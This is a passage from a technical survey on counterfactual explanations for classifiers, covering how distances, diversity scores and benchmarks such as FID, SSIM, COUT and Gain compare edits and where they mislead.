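A single counterfactual shows that one change flips a prediction, but users often want to know more. Suppose a classifier labels a portrait "blond", and a search returns three edited copies that lose the label. One has slightly darker hair, another has much darker hair, and the third has a beard. With a suitable way to compare the copies, one could tell the user that the slight darkening is the smallest change and that there are only two distinct reasons among the three, hair color and the beard. Over thousands of portraits, one could also report how common each reason is and whether another classifier relies on beards too.

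These statements need different comparisons, and a bad distance can spoil each of them:

| Statement | What one has to compare | What a bad distance does |
|---|---|---|
| This change is smaller than that one | Distances from one query to several counterfactuals | Ranks a meaningless change as the smallest |
| These two counterfactuals give the same reason | Two changes to one query | Counts two versions of one change as two reasons, or merges two reasons into one |
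| This reason is common | Changes to many queries | Groups people by how they look instead of by what changed |
| These two models rely on different things | Changes to the same queries under each model | Rules out the change that would tell the models apart |

In this sense, the distance limits how deep an explanation can be. If none of these comparisons works, the explanation only lists inputs that change the answer.

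There is no agreed measure of depth. Bender and colleagues come close with *sufficiency*, a requirement from older work on expert systems that an explanation contain enough information to act on. They measure it by how much two counterfactuals for the same image differ, so it is a diversity score. But *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review, finds that researchers define diversity differently and seldom discuss their choice. It links this to a lack of consensus about what makes a good explanation.

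The size of a change can be hard to judge even in a table where every column has a name. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) repairs counterfactuals that break the rules of a database, such as the rule that a flat with fewer bedrooms and bathrooms than another can't have more floor space. The method moves each faulty row to the nearest row that obeys the rules, and the paper tested three definitions of "nearest" on the Adult income data. The first counted changed columns, and the second scaled changes by the MAD. The third used penalties set by hand, such as 4 for a move from farming to a professional job and infinity for a change from widowed to never married.

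Repairs changed 2.55 columns on average under all three definitions. Repairs chosen using the MAD-scaled distance and those chosen using the hand-set costs were equally small by the MAD-scaled distance, averaging 5.21 in both cases. Under the hand-set costs, however, the first set averaged 96.5 and the second 5.7. Many of the repairs chosen using the MAD-scaled distance therefore involved changes that are difficult or impossible in real life.

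### Diversity scores and the determinant

Most diversity scores summarise the distances between the counterfactuals for one query. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives the two simplest, which are the average distance over all pairs and the average share of columns in which a pair differs.

A more elaborate score comes from DiCE, the method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. DiCE searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ together by minimising

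$$\frac1k\sum_i\ell\bigl(f(c_i),y'\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}.$$

The entries of the matrix $K$ are similarities. An entry is 1 if two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, the determinant is

$$\det K=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^2},$$

which is 0.17 at a distance of 0.1, 0.75 at 1 and 0.99 at 10.

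If two counterfactuals are identical, $K$ has two identical rows and its determinant is 0, however different the others are. The average distance can be high even when the set contains duplicates. For example, if four counterfactuals lie on a line, two at 0 and two at 10, their average distance is 6.7, although only two are distinct. Spacing them evenly from 0 to 10 lowers the average to 5.6 but raises the determinant from 0 to 0.84.

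Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four tabular datasets, with 500 people from each. They measured diversity as the average distance between counterfactuals, which differs from the objective DiCE optimizes. When they asked for ten counterfactuals per person on a set of loan records, DiCE's differed from one another in the numerical columns up to eleven times as much as the baselines' did. On the COMPAS bail data, repeating an ordinary search from ten random starts mostly gave duplicates or failures. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the query, as more diverse counterfactuals usually are.

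They also tried to measure how much a person could learn from a set of counterfactuals. They replaced the person with a simple classifier that had only the query and up to ten counterfactuals, and gave each new point the label of the nearest example. On random points around the query, it matched the explained model's predictions about as well as LIME, a method that fits a linear model to 5,000 samples. This may be the most direct attempt to score depth, but it also depends on the distance used to find the nearest example.

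The determinant stops being useful when distances are large. Unrelated latent codes with 512 numbers each are usually 31 to 33 apart, because distances concentrate in high dimensions. The determinant is 0.9990 at 31 and 0.9991 at 33, so nearly every pair scores 0.999. Larger sets don't help much. Ten codes that are all 31 apart score 0.963, and ten that are all 33 apart score 0.967.

This affects the search as well as the score. The slope of the two-point determinant is $2/(1+d)^3$, which is 1.5 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.00006 at 32, so a search that starts from unrelated codes is barely pushed towards more diverse ones. Dividing all distances by 32 would restore the slope, but the scores would then range only from 0.74 to 0.76, because the distances hardly differ.

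Similar saturation appears in published results. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* reports several diversity scores for sets of five counterfactuals. One version of its method has an extra rule that each repaired row must differ from earlier ones by more than one MAD in at least two columns:

| Data and method | Determinant | Average distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
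| Adult, DiCE | 0.976 | 21.7 | 12.3 |
| Adult, repaired with the extra rule | 0.959 | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| New York housing, repaired without the extra rule | 0.714 | 21.3 | 3.2 |
| New York housing, repaired with the extra rule | 0.913 | 21.4 | 5.1 |

On the Adult data, repair reduced the average distance by a quarter and the determinant by less than 2%. On the housing data, the extra rule left the average distance almost unchanged but raised the determinant considerably by removing near-duplicates. A high determinant is therefore evidence that a set has few near-duplicates, but only weak evidence of how far the set spreads. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) still uses the determinant, computing it from straight-line distances between normalised columns.

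One way to avoid saturation is to keep the search in a small region. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) does this by extending CLUE, a method that explains why a model is uncertain. CLUE searches a VAE's latent space for a change that would make the model confident, such as closing a gap in an ambiguous digit. The variant δ-CLUE starts from many random codes within a distance δ of the query's code and stays within that distance, but many of its results are redundant.

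Another variant, ∇-CLUE, searches for ten codes at once and rewards a high determinant. For digits, the radius δ was 4, so no two codes could be more than 8 apart. As Ley and colleagues increased the reward, almost all their other diversity measures rose, and the model's confidence fell only slightly. The published curves come from only the eight most uncertain inputs in each dataset.

One of those other measures is *coverage*. For each feature, it adds the largest increase and the largest decrease in the set, then averages these sums over the features. Another is the number of distinct labels among the counterfactuals. An unclear digit might turn into a clear 7 or a clear 9, and a user can understand that difference without measuring a distance. This count is useless for a yes-or-no classifier, because all the counterfactuals have the same label by definition.

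### Comparing the direction of two changes

A set of counterfactuals can score well on diversity and still repeat one reason. Suppose that in the example of the blond portrait, one latent number controls how dark the hair is and another controls the length of the beard. The changes might be $(1,0)$ for slightly darker hair, $(3,0)$ for much darker hair and $(0,1)$ for the beard. The straight-line distance between the two hair changes is 2, but the distance between slightly darker hair and the beard is only 1.41, even though those two changes give different reasons.

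The angle between the changes gives a better answer here. The cosine is 1 for the two hair changes, because they point the same way, and 0 for hair and beard. Rodríguez and colleagues build this into their method, DiVE, which searches for several latent changes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ at once and adds the penalty

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}\left(\frac{\epsilon_i\cdot\epsilon_j}{\|\epsilon_i\|_2\,\|\epsilon_j\|_2}\right)^2}.$$

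The penalty is zero when all the changes are at right angles to one another. Because it squares the cosine, it treats lightening the hair and darkening it as the same reason, which makes sense if the question is whether the classifier uses hair colour.

Two changes at right angles in latent space can still both affect a smile, for example, because several latent numbers may control one property. A variant of DiVE therefore estimates how strongly each latent number affects the classifier and which numbers act together. It sorts the numbers into groups and lets each counterfactual change only one group.

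For a classifier of young faces, Rodríguez and colleagues counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's prediction but a reference network detected no change in age. DiVE's counterfactuals were non-trivial 51% of the time with the grouping and 44% without it, compared with 5% for Progressive Exaggeration, an older GAN method. Progressive Exaggeration changed the fewest facial attributes per image, an average of 3.7 against 4.6 for DiVE with grouping, but its changes were the least informative because they nearly always made the person look older or younger.

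The direction of a change also depends on the latent coordinates, as in the twisted generator from the discussion of latent codes. Suppose that in the original generator the first latent number controls the beard, and two people with codes $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ both get the same edit, an increase of 1 in that number. Both changes are $(1,0)$, so their cosine is 1. In the twisted generator, the same edits move the first person's code from $(1,0)$ to $(-2,0)$ and the second person's from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,0)$. The changes are now $(-3,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so their cosine is −1, even though the images are the same as before.

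For two changes to the same query, one could instead use the angle between their paths along the generated surface. Syrota and colleagues proved that this angle is identifiable under their assumptions. The method doesn't extend easily to changes to different queries, because on a curved surface one has to carry a direction from one point to the other before comparing it, and the result depends on the route.

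### Finding common reasons across many queries

Finding out how common a reason is requires comparing counterfactuals from different queries. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* compares the images themselves. It takes brain scans and photographs of skin lesions that a classifier judged healthy and turns them into images that the classifier judges diseased. For the images on which every method succeeded, it measures all pairwise distances between the originals and between their counterfactuals, using $L_1$, $L_2$, LPIPS and SSIM, an older measure of similarity in image structure.

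The GAN's counterfactuals were much closer to one another than the original images were. The GAN was turning different patients' scans into nearly the same image. A diffusion method showed a similar trend on skin lesions, but on brain scans its counterfactuals were further apart than the originals. The paper's own method, which changes a small region using pixel values that the classifier treats as evidence of disease, left the distribution of distances unchanged.

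The collapse is a useful warning, since a picture that is the same for everyone can't explain much about an individual patient. Its cause is hard to establish, but the GAN may have learned a shortcut, and the paper suggests that shortcuts in the classifier may have made the collapse worse.

Unchanged distances are weaker evidence of quality. If $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are the counterfactuals of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the triangle inequality gives

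$$\bigl|d(x_1',x_2')-d(x_1,x_2)\bigr|\le d(x_1,x_1')+d(x_2,x_2')$$

for any metric, including $L_1$ and $L_2$. A method that makes small edits is therefore bound to leave the pairwise distances nearly unchanged.

Nor can pairwise distances between images show whether patients share a reason. Suppose every counterfactual adds the same bright spot $\delta$ to the scan. Then

$$(x_1+\delta)-(x_2+\delta)=x_1-x_2,$$

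and every $L_p$ distance stays exactly the same, although all the patients have the same explanation. One has to compare the changes instead of the images.

GLAM-CLUE, another method by Ley and colleagues, learns a single change for a whole group of uncertain inputs. The change is one list of numbers, which is added to each input's code. On ambiguous handwritten fours, 98% of the results were classified as fours, compared with 87% for CLUE, which searched separately for each image without requiring the digit to stay the same. Once trained, GLAM-CLUE took 0.024 seconds per image, while CLUE took 4.7.

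A shared change is easy to report, and its success suggests that many of these fours were ambiguous for similar reasons. But it can also hide differences within the group. If half the group needs a step of +1 and the other half a step of −1, the average step is 0, which leaves both halves unchanged.

*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) looks for such divisions by encoding the images of a class with a diffusion autoencoder and clustering the codes with k-means. A linear classifier then finds one direction for each cluster, and the method moves the query's code along each direction in turn. To test the method, Jain et al. gave two facial attributes the same label, for example by putting "young" and "smiling" into one class, and checked whether it could separate them again. They edited faces with neither attribute and used another network to check whether each face had gained the intended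 one.

Across four such pairs of attributes, 83% of DifCluE's counterfactuals gained the right attribute, compared with 53% for DISSECT, an earlier method. The gap is large, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the checking network makes errors. For blond hair, about one in five of its positive labels was wrong.

Jain and colleagues also report that a classifier could tell DISSECT's two kinds of counterfactual apart with 95% accuracy, and DifCluE's with 93%. The methods are about equally diverse by this measure, yet DISSECT recovered the intended reasons much less often. A classifier can therefore reliably separate two sets of images even when the differences between them don't reflect the intended reasons.

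DifCluE's k-means step uses straight-line distance between codes, so it can find a division only if the encoder has already separated the groups. The test also had exactly two groups to find, a number that a user wouldn't normally know. The clusters come from labelled images, so they show how a class varies but not which of those variations a particular classifier uses.

Bender and colleagues avoid that last problem by clustering the changes that flip the explained model's prediction. Their method, SCE, uses a form of k-means based on cosine similarity and ranks each cluster by the size of its average change. With it, they found that covering the smile with heavy makeup or drawing a dark outline around the face could remove a smile classifier's "smiling" label. This clustering still assumes that the same edit has a similar direction for different people.

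### Telling two models apart

To compare what two models rely on, one can explain the same queries under both models, with the same generator and distance. Any systematic difference in the changes should then come from the models. Rodríguez and colleagues did this with their gender-biased smile classifier and with a second classifier trained without that bias. They used a reference network to count how often a counterfactual changed a person's apparent gender:

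| Method | Adding a smile: biased | Adding a smile: unbiased | Removing a smile: biased | Removing a smile: unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 12% | 7% | 35% | 8% |
| xGEM+ | 29% | 13% | 33% | 15% |
| DiVE | 22% | 10% | 36% | 7% |
| Estimated bias of the classifier | 75% | 4% | 67% | 0% |

All three methods correctly showed more gender changes for the biased classifier, but they greatly understated the difference between the models. When adding a smile, DiVE found a gap of 12 percentage points, compared with an estimated 71. One possible reason is that the methods search for small edits, which favours changing only the mouth.

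Progressive Exaggeration also trains its image generator on the same data as the classifier, so its two sets of results may differ partly because of the generators. DiVE avoids this problem because its generator was not trained on the biased data. Both tests worked because the researchers already suspected a gender bias and had a network to detect gender.

### Comparing by named attributes

Named attributes make such comparisons easier to read, since a change in "smiling" means the same thing for every portrait. Bender and colleagues run the query and the counterfactual through a network that scores 40 facial attributes, and record the difference between the two lists of scores as $\Delta$. They then calculate

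$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|},\qquad \text{Diversity}=1-\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|_2\,\|\Delta_2\|_2},$$

where the average leaves out the largest entry, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ belong to two counterfactuals for the same query. If the beard score changes by 4 and the other scores by 0.4 on average, sparsity is 0.9. Diversity is 0 for changes in the same direction, 1 for unrelated changes and 2 for opposite ones. Darker hair and lighter hair therefore count as maximally diverse, whereas DiVE's penalty treats them as repeats.

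For a classifier of blond hair, the results were:

| Method | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| DiME | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| SCE | 0.79 | 0.76 |

SCE makes its counterfactuals diverse by using a lock that stops each new one from repeating earlier changes. The lock works on latent codes and pixels, so the attribute score is a partly independent check of their diversity.

On artificial images of a grey square against a plain background, removing the lock reduced diversity from 0.96 to 0.07 but had much less effect on usefulness. In a simulated repair, a program with access to the truth used the counterfactuals to correct the classifier's training data, after which the classifier's errors fell by 93% with the lock and 90% without it. These images had only one misleading feature, so a second reason may not have helped much.

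Both formulas ignore the size of a change and cover only the searches that succeeded. On the images of squares, ACE had a sparsity of 0.995 but flipped just 3.4% of the predictions.

Attributes can also group together changes that should be kept separate. Rodríguez and colleagues use different brands of sunglasses as an example of counterfactuals that are not diverse, which is usually right. But suppose a smile classifier misclassifies faces when dark lenses hide the creases around the eyes, and also mistakes the curved lower rims of clear reading glasses for raised cheeks. One counterfactual adds dark glasses and the other adds clear ones. If "eyeglasses" is the only relevant attribute, the score changes might be $(5,\,0.2)$ and $(5,\,-0.2)$, where the second number is a small change in some other attribute. Diversity is then 0.003, so a developer would see one fault instead of two.

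A separate attribute for dark lenses would solve this, but someone would have to think of it before collecting the labels. A feature distance would probably reflect the difference between the two pairs of glasses, but it would also reflect the difference between two brands of dark glasses, which may not matter to the classifier. One could test that by swapping the glasses in several portraits and checking whether the prediction changes.

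The measure fails differently when no attribute describes the change. Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to the corner of portraits so that it tended to appear with smiles, and the classifier learned to use it. None of the 40 facial attributes describes such a tag, so removing it might change the attribute scores only by noise, such as $(0.02,\,-0.01,\,0.01)$ in one counterfactual and $(-0.01,\,0.02,\,0.01)$ in another. The cosine of these two lists is −0.5, which gives a diversity of 1.5. Two copies of the same edit would then score as more diverse than a beard and a change of hair colour.

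Bender and colleagues had inserted the tags themselves, so they could use masks of the tags' positions as ground truth. A developer who doesn't know about an artefact has no such mask. With an ordinary convolutional classifier, SCE had a diversity of 0.31 on these images, while none of the other methods exceeded 0.02.

When all the attribute changes are small, one precaution is to ignore the cosine and check whether the image has changed anyway. A single distance such as LPIPS may not be enough, because it averages over positions and a tag in the corner occupies few of them. A map of the changed pixels would show the tag clearly, even if the attribute scores and the average distance had barely changed.

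## Testing a distance against benchmarks and human judgement

A method that minimises a distance will usually do best when counterfactuals are compared by that distance. In the earlier example, the model's score, $3x_1+x_2$, has to rise by 10. Searching with $L_1$ gives the change $(3.33, 0)$, and searching with $L_2$ gives $(3, 1)$. The first change is smaller by $L_1$ (3.33 against 4), and the second is smaller by $L_2$ (3.16 against 3.33). These comparisons only confirm that each search minimised its own distance, and they don't show which counterfactual explains the model better.

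The same circularity puts new distances at a disadvantage. If someone designs a distance because pixel distance is misleading, the resulting counterfactuals will tend to be farther from the original images in pixels, and so will score worse on a benchmark based on pixel distance. On animal faces, for example, REVISE ranked first when distance was measured by pixel $L_2$, and PCG ranked first when it was measured in robust features.

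Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, show how large the effect can be. They compared the Wachter search, run on pixels with an $L_1$ distance, with the prototype method and a method that edits the codes of an invertible network. They scored each method by the sum of the $L_1$ and $L_2$ distances (lower is better). The Wachter search averaged 16 on handwritten digits, the prototype method 43 and the invertible network 99. The averages on celebrity faces were 147, 344 and 684. The Wachter search scored best by a wide margin both times, although its images looked less realistic than those of the invertible network.

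Minimising a distance doesn't guarantee a win, because a search can miss the minimum. Hvilshøj and colleagues also used FakeMNIST, a dataset in which ten pixels in the top left corner encode the label and the digit in the picture is random. There the invertible network averaged 6.8 and the Wachter search 11.6. (The two methods explained different classifiers, which may account for part of the gap.)

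### What FID and SSIM measure

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. One runs every image through a network, usually the Inception-V3 image classifier, and records its features. For each set one then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\bigr).$$

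With a single feature, the FID is $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. If the feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the original images, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the counterfactuals, the FID is $9+4=13$.

The FID doesn't depend on which counterfactual belongs to which query. Suppose three portraits have feature values of 1, 2 and 3, and their counterfactuals have values of 2, 3 and 1. Every image has changed, but the FID is zero. A generator that produced random realistic portraits, regardless of the queries, could also get a very good FID. Nor does the FID depend on the shape of a distribution. If half the values are −1 and half are 1, the FID between them and a standard bell curve is zero, because both have the same mean and standard deviation.

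FID also depends on the reference set. If a method turns cats into dogs, even a perfect set of dogs gets a high FID when compared with the original cats. Comparing them with real dogs avoids this, but then the score doesn't reflect whether each dog resembles the cat it was made from. Small samples also make FID less reliable. The usual Inception features have 2,048 numbers per image, so their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a few hundred images give only a rough estimate of it.

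SSIM, the structural similarity index, does compare one image with another. At each position it takes a small window from both and computes

$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two windows. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small and prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the final score is the average over all positions.

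SSIM tolerates a modest change in overall brightness better than pixel distance does, but it shares some of its faults. Shifting the one-pixel stripes sideways by one pixel makes every window nearly the negative of the original, so the score falls close to −1 for two pictures that look the same. Averaging also hides changes to small areas. If an edit to the mouth affects 1% of the positions and the score there drops from 1 to 0, the average is still 0.99.

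### Good scores for tiny changes

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested whether common scores can distinguish realistic counterfactuals from tiny, adversarial-looking ones. They used pixel distance, FID and an *oracle score*, which is the share of successful counterfactuals that a separately trained classifier also assigns to the target class. Adversarial changes tend to exploit one network, so they should often fail to change another network's prediction.

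| | Digits: $L_1+L_2$ | Digits: FID | Digits: oracle | Faces: $L_1+L_2$ | Faces: FID | Faces: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter search | 16 | 50 | 73% | 147 | 206 | 83% |
| Prototype method | 43 | 308 | 38% | 344 | 484 | 33% |
| Invertible network | 99 | 91 | 93% | 684 | 98 | 90% |

On digits, FID gave the Wachter search a better score than the invertible network, even though the invertible network's examples looked better. On faces, FID ranked the invertible network first. Hvilshøj and colleagues suggest that tiny changes may be lost in the network that computes the features, or may not affect the means and covariances that FID compares.

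Their choice of network may also explain the result. The images were too small for Inception, so they took features from a network identical to the one the Wachter search was explaining. If an adversarial four makes this network predict a nine, the network's features for that image are probably also typical of a nine. The features of the whole set could then stay close to those of real digits.

Another common score, IM1, divides the counterfactual's reconstruction error under an autoencoder trained on the target class by its error under one trained on the query's class. A low value should mean that the image fits its new class. The invertible network did best on digits but worst on faces, where it scored 1.03, compared with 0.98 for the Wachter search and 0.99 for the prototype method. A tiny change adds little to either autoencoder's error, which may be why IM1 barely separates these methods.

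The oracle score ranked the methods sensibly but depends on the oracle. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of the same digit counterfactuals and trained new scoring networks for the rescaled images. The oracle score fell from 73% to 48% for the Wachter search, but only from 93% to 92% for the invertible network. Rescaling also cut the Wachter search's FID from 50 to 25. Scores from papers that prepare their images differently are therefore not comparable.

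*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan et al., 2025) provides a second benchmark. Its method, Mirror-CFE, treats the decision boundary as a mirror in the classifier's feature space. It reflects the query's features across the boundary and trains a generator to produce an image for each point between the features and their reflection. A user can stop just past the boundary or continue to the reflection.

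They compared it with five methods, among them REVISE and CEM, which edits pixels under an $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalty. PGD is an adversarial attack, ExpGAN uses a GAN, and C3LT is the method of Khorram and Li. These are the results on handwritten digits, with the flip rate measured again after blurring each counterfactual to remove fine patterns:

| Method | $L_1$ | LPIPS | FID | Flip rate | Flip rate after blurring |
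|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.42 | 0.31 | 15.6 | 100% | 74% |
| REVISE | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 2% | 15% |
| CEM | 0.32 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 3% | 16% |
| ExpGAN | 0.25 | 0.31 | 26.2 | 100% | 61% |
| C3LT | 0.17 | 0.25 | 9.0 | 100% | 79% |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 100% | 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, at the reflection | 0.26 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 100% | 99% |

REVISE had the best $L_1$ and FID, and CEM had the best LPIPS. The same two methods led on images of blood cells, though REVISE tied with Mirror-CFE on $L_1$. But REVISE found no counterfactual for 21% of the blood cells, and CEM found none for 46% of the images in Fashion-MNIST, a third dataset.

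The good scores seem to come from images that hardly changed, which is a simpler explanation than the adversarial examples Chowdhury and colleagues suspect. Such an image is close to its query whether or not it flips the prediction. Across the three datasets, only 2% to 19% of the images from REVISE and CEM received the target label, so most of them weren't successful attacks. PGD, the one deliberate attack, had the largest $L_1$ distance on digits.

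Mirror-CFE's own images are better evidence that adversarial examples can get better distance scores. On Fashion-MNIST, its images from just past the boundary had the best $L_1$, LPIPS and FID of any method, but Chowdhury and colleagues judged two of the three examples they published from this setting to be adversarial. Images at the reflection looked more like the target class, although their $L_1$ distance rose from 0.12 to 0.25 and their FID from 2.8 to 4.4.

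After blurring, 99% of the images from just past the boundary still received the target label, so the blurring test didn't reveal the problem. It also didn't reveal PGD on the blood cells, where the flip rate stayed at 99%. A high flip rate after blurring is therefore weak evidence that a change is meaningful.

Chowdhury and colleagues ran into the same problem during training. When they penalised the $L_1$ distance to the query, their generator learned to add invisible noise. They replaced the penalty with one that compares ratios. If a counterfactual is twice as far from a real target image as from the query in the classifier's feature space, the same should be roughly true in pixel space. This ties pixel distance to the classifier's features, although the examples from just past the boundary show that it doesn't rule out adversarial results.

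### COUT and trade-off curves

A method can lower its distance by changing the image too little, so *Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026) compares methods over a range of edit strengths. Its counterfactuals explain the decisions of deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as real or manipulated. Each counterfactual is a manipulated image edited so that the detector labels it "real".

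Their main score is COUT (counterfactual transition), which Khorram and Li had used earlier. One ranks the pixels by how much they differ between query and counterfactual, then copies them into the query in ten steps, starting with the most changed. After each step $t$ one records the detector's score $s_k(t)$ for class $k$. The area under the resulting curve is

$$A_k=\frac{1}{10}\left[\frac{s_k(0)}{2}+\sum_{t=1}^{9}s_k(t)+\frac{s_k(10)}{2}\right],$$

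and COUT is $A_{\text{target}}-A_{\text{query}}$, which lies between −1 and 1.

If the detector switches completely from "manipulated" to "real" after the first step, $A_{\text{target}}=0.95$ and $A_{\text{query}}=0.05$, so COUT is 0.9. If it switches only after the last step, COUT is −0.9, even though the finished counterfactual may be equally successful. A high COUT therefore means the most heavily edited pixels are enough to change the decision.

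Ntrougkas and colleagues argue that LPIPS and SSIM are poorly suited to comparing such edits because they saturate. The scores change little after a small but decisive edit and a lot after a large, irrelevant one. They also point out that neither higher nor lower values of LPIPS, SSIM or FID are always better here. Counterfactuals identical to their queries would score perfectly on all three but explain nothing.

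They therefore vary each method's edit strength and plot COUT against the FID between queries and counterfactuals. A method is better if it reaches a higher COUT at the same FID. For a table, they take each method's highest COUT at an FID between 10 and 30, where by their judgement the edits are visible and the person remains recognisable. These are the results for one of two detectors on 400 manipulated images from FaceForensics++:

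| Method | Flip rate | COUT | FID | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | 100% | 0.19 | 14.3 | 0.018 | 0.963 |
| ACE | 55% | −0.10 | 28.0 | 0.033 | 0.960 |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 98% | 0.44 | 18.7 | 0.053 | 0.913 |
| Counter-DECEIVR | 99.8% | 0.82 | 18.7 | 0.036 | 0.963 |

DISC, which fits a small network to each query image, has the same SSIM as Counter-DECEIVR and half its LPIPS distance, but a far lower COUT. This is consistent with the claim that SSIM misses important differences, but testing saturation directly would require changing the strength of an edit and checking how each score responds.

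Another of their experiments removed the heat map that normally confines Counter-DECEIVR's edits to the regions that matter to the detector, and the edits spread over the image. SSIM fell from 0.963 to 0.866 and LPIPS rose by more than half, while FID rose by only 14%. SSIM and LPIPS thus reflected these broad edits more clearly than FID did, though they may miss small decisive ones.

Plotting a curve makes it harder to get a good score by choosing a convenient edit strength. Circularity remains a concern, because Counter-DECEIVR uses the detector's gradient and heat map to put changes where the detector is sensitive, and COUT uses the same detector to check whether the changed pixels matter. Ntrougkas and colleagues reply that COUT orders the pixels by the size of the change for every method. Although the procedure is the same, Counter-DECEIVR still targets what COUT measures more directly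 than the other methods do. Adding the heat map raised its COUT from 0.62 to 0.82.

COUT and FID also can't exclude adversarial examples. A successful one-pixel attack would change the decision at the first step, giving a COUT of about 0.9, and leave the FID close to zero. These scores would place it in the best corner of the plot. The lower limit of 10 on FID would keep it out of the table, but an attack that scattered stronger noise might still qualify.

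### A benchmark without proximity scores

In their latest work, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, the group behind SCE (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) abandons proximity scores. They report no FID, LPIPS, face similarity or $L_p$ distance. They object to FID because it evaluates a set of images, while a user sees one explanation at a time. As in their earlier work, they object to proximity because it rewards many small changes scattered over an image.

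They replace these scores with several others. The *non-adversarial flip rate* is the share of queries for which the counterfactual flips the predictions of both the explained model and a second classifier trained to imitate it. The *non-adversarial rate* is the share of counterfactuals flipping the explained model's prediction that also flip the second classifier's. Another score measures whether an edit mainly changes the feature the explained model relies on most.

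For diversity and sparsity, a separate network reduces each image to two numbers, such as how blond the hair is and how male the face looks. If an edit changes these numbers by $\Delta$, its sparsity is

$$\frac{\sqrt2-|\Delta|_1/|\Delta|_2}{\sqrt2-1}.$$

Sparsity is 1 for an edit that changes only the hair number and 0 for an edit that changes both numbers equally. Unintended changes lower it quickly. If the hair number changes by 3 and the other by 1, sparsity is 0.36.

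The score they trust most is *Gain*, which measures whether counterfactuals help to repair a classifier. In one test, a classifier learned to recognise blond hair from portraits in which the person's sex predicted the label 98% of the time. A teacher, usually another network without this bias, inspects the counterfactuals that flip the classifier's prediction. It discards those in which the hair colour changed and adds those in which only something irrelevant changed to the training data, with their original labels. The classifier is then retrained, and Gain is the share of its error that this removes on real test images where sex and hair colour are balanced. An increase in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, is a Gain of 25%.

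Bender and colleagues compared their own method, DiDAE, with others on this task. DiDAE moves an image's embedding along one direction at a time and decodes the result with a diffusion model, while DAE, an older diffusion autoencoder, uses one direction for each classifier. All values are percentages:

| Method | Non-adversarial flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Diversity | Sparsity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
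| DAE | 54 | 95 | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| FastDiME | 8 | 29 | 29 | 35 | 13 |
| SCE | 97 | 97 | 23 | 30 | 23 |
| DiDAE | 59 | 83 | 72 | 61 | 36 |

SCE clearly leads on the first two scores, but DiDAE has the higher Gain. On an unselected sample of portraits, SCE often flipped the prediction with masks and textures that didn't look like part of a real face. Such changes can fool several classifiers trained on the same data, so agreement between two classifiers doesn't prove that a change is meaningful. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this, so they rank Gain as the strongest evidence, followed by random samples and then the other scores.

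A clear edit can also lower the flip rate. If the classifier relies equally on hair colour and sex, changing only the hair leaves the other cue in place, and the prediction may not flip. Changing both flips it more reliably but makes it harder to see which change mattered.

DiDAE also benefits from circularity, because its editing directions for portraits come from the same attribute labels that Bender and colleagues used to train the scoring network. They note that this favours DiDAE on diversity, sparsity and the score for the dominant feature. Gain is stronger evidence because it doesn't use the two numbers this network produces. On artificial images of squares, where SCE's editing of separate regions works well, SCE had a higher Gain than DiDAE, at 91 compared with 77.

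Gain also has weaknesses. It depends on the teacher, and in one run on the blond-hair task it fell from 33 to 21 when the teacher judged whole groups of similar edits instead of single images. Bender and colleagues also claim that Gain is immune to meaningless edits because the classifier learns nothing from them, but this may be too strong. If an invisible pattern flips the prediction without changing the hair, the teacher could add the image to the training data with its original label. That is a form of adversarial training, which can change the features a classifier relies on.

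A high Gain shows that a set of counterfactuals contained useful training images, but not that a person could have learned the same thing by looking at them. Bender and colleagues say their evaluation still lacks a human study in which participants don't know which method made each image.

### Counterfactuals drawn by people

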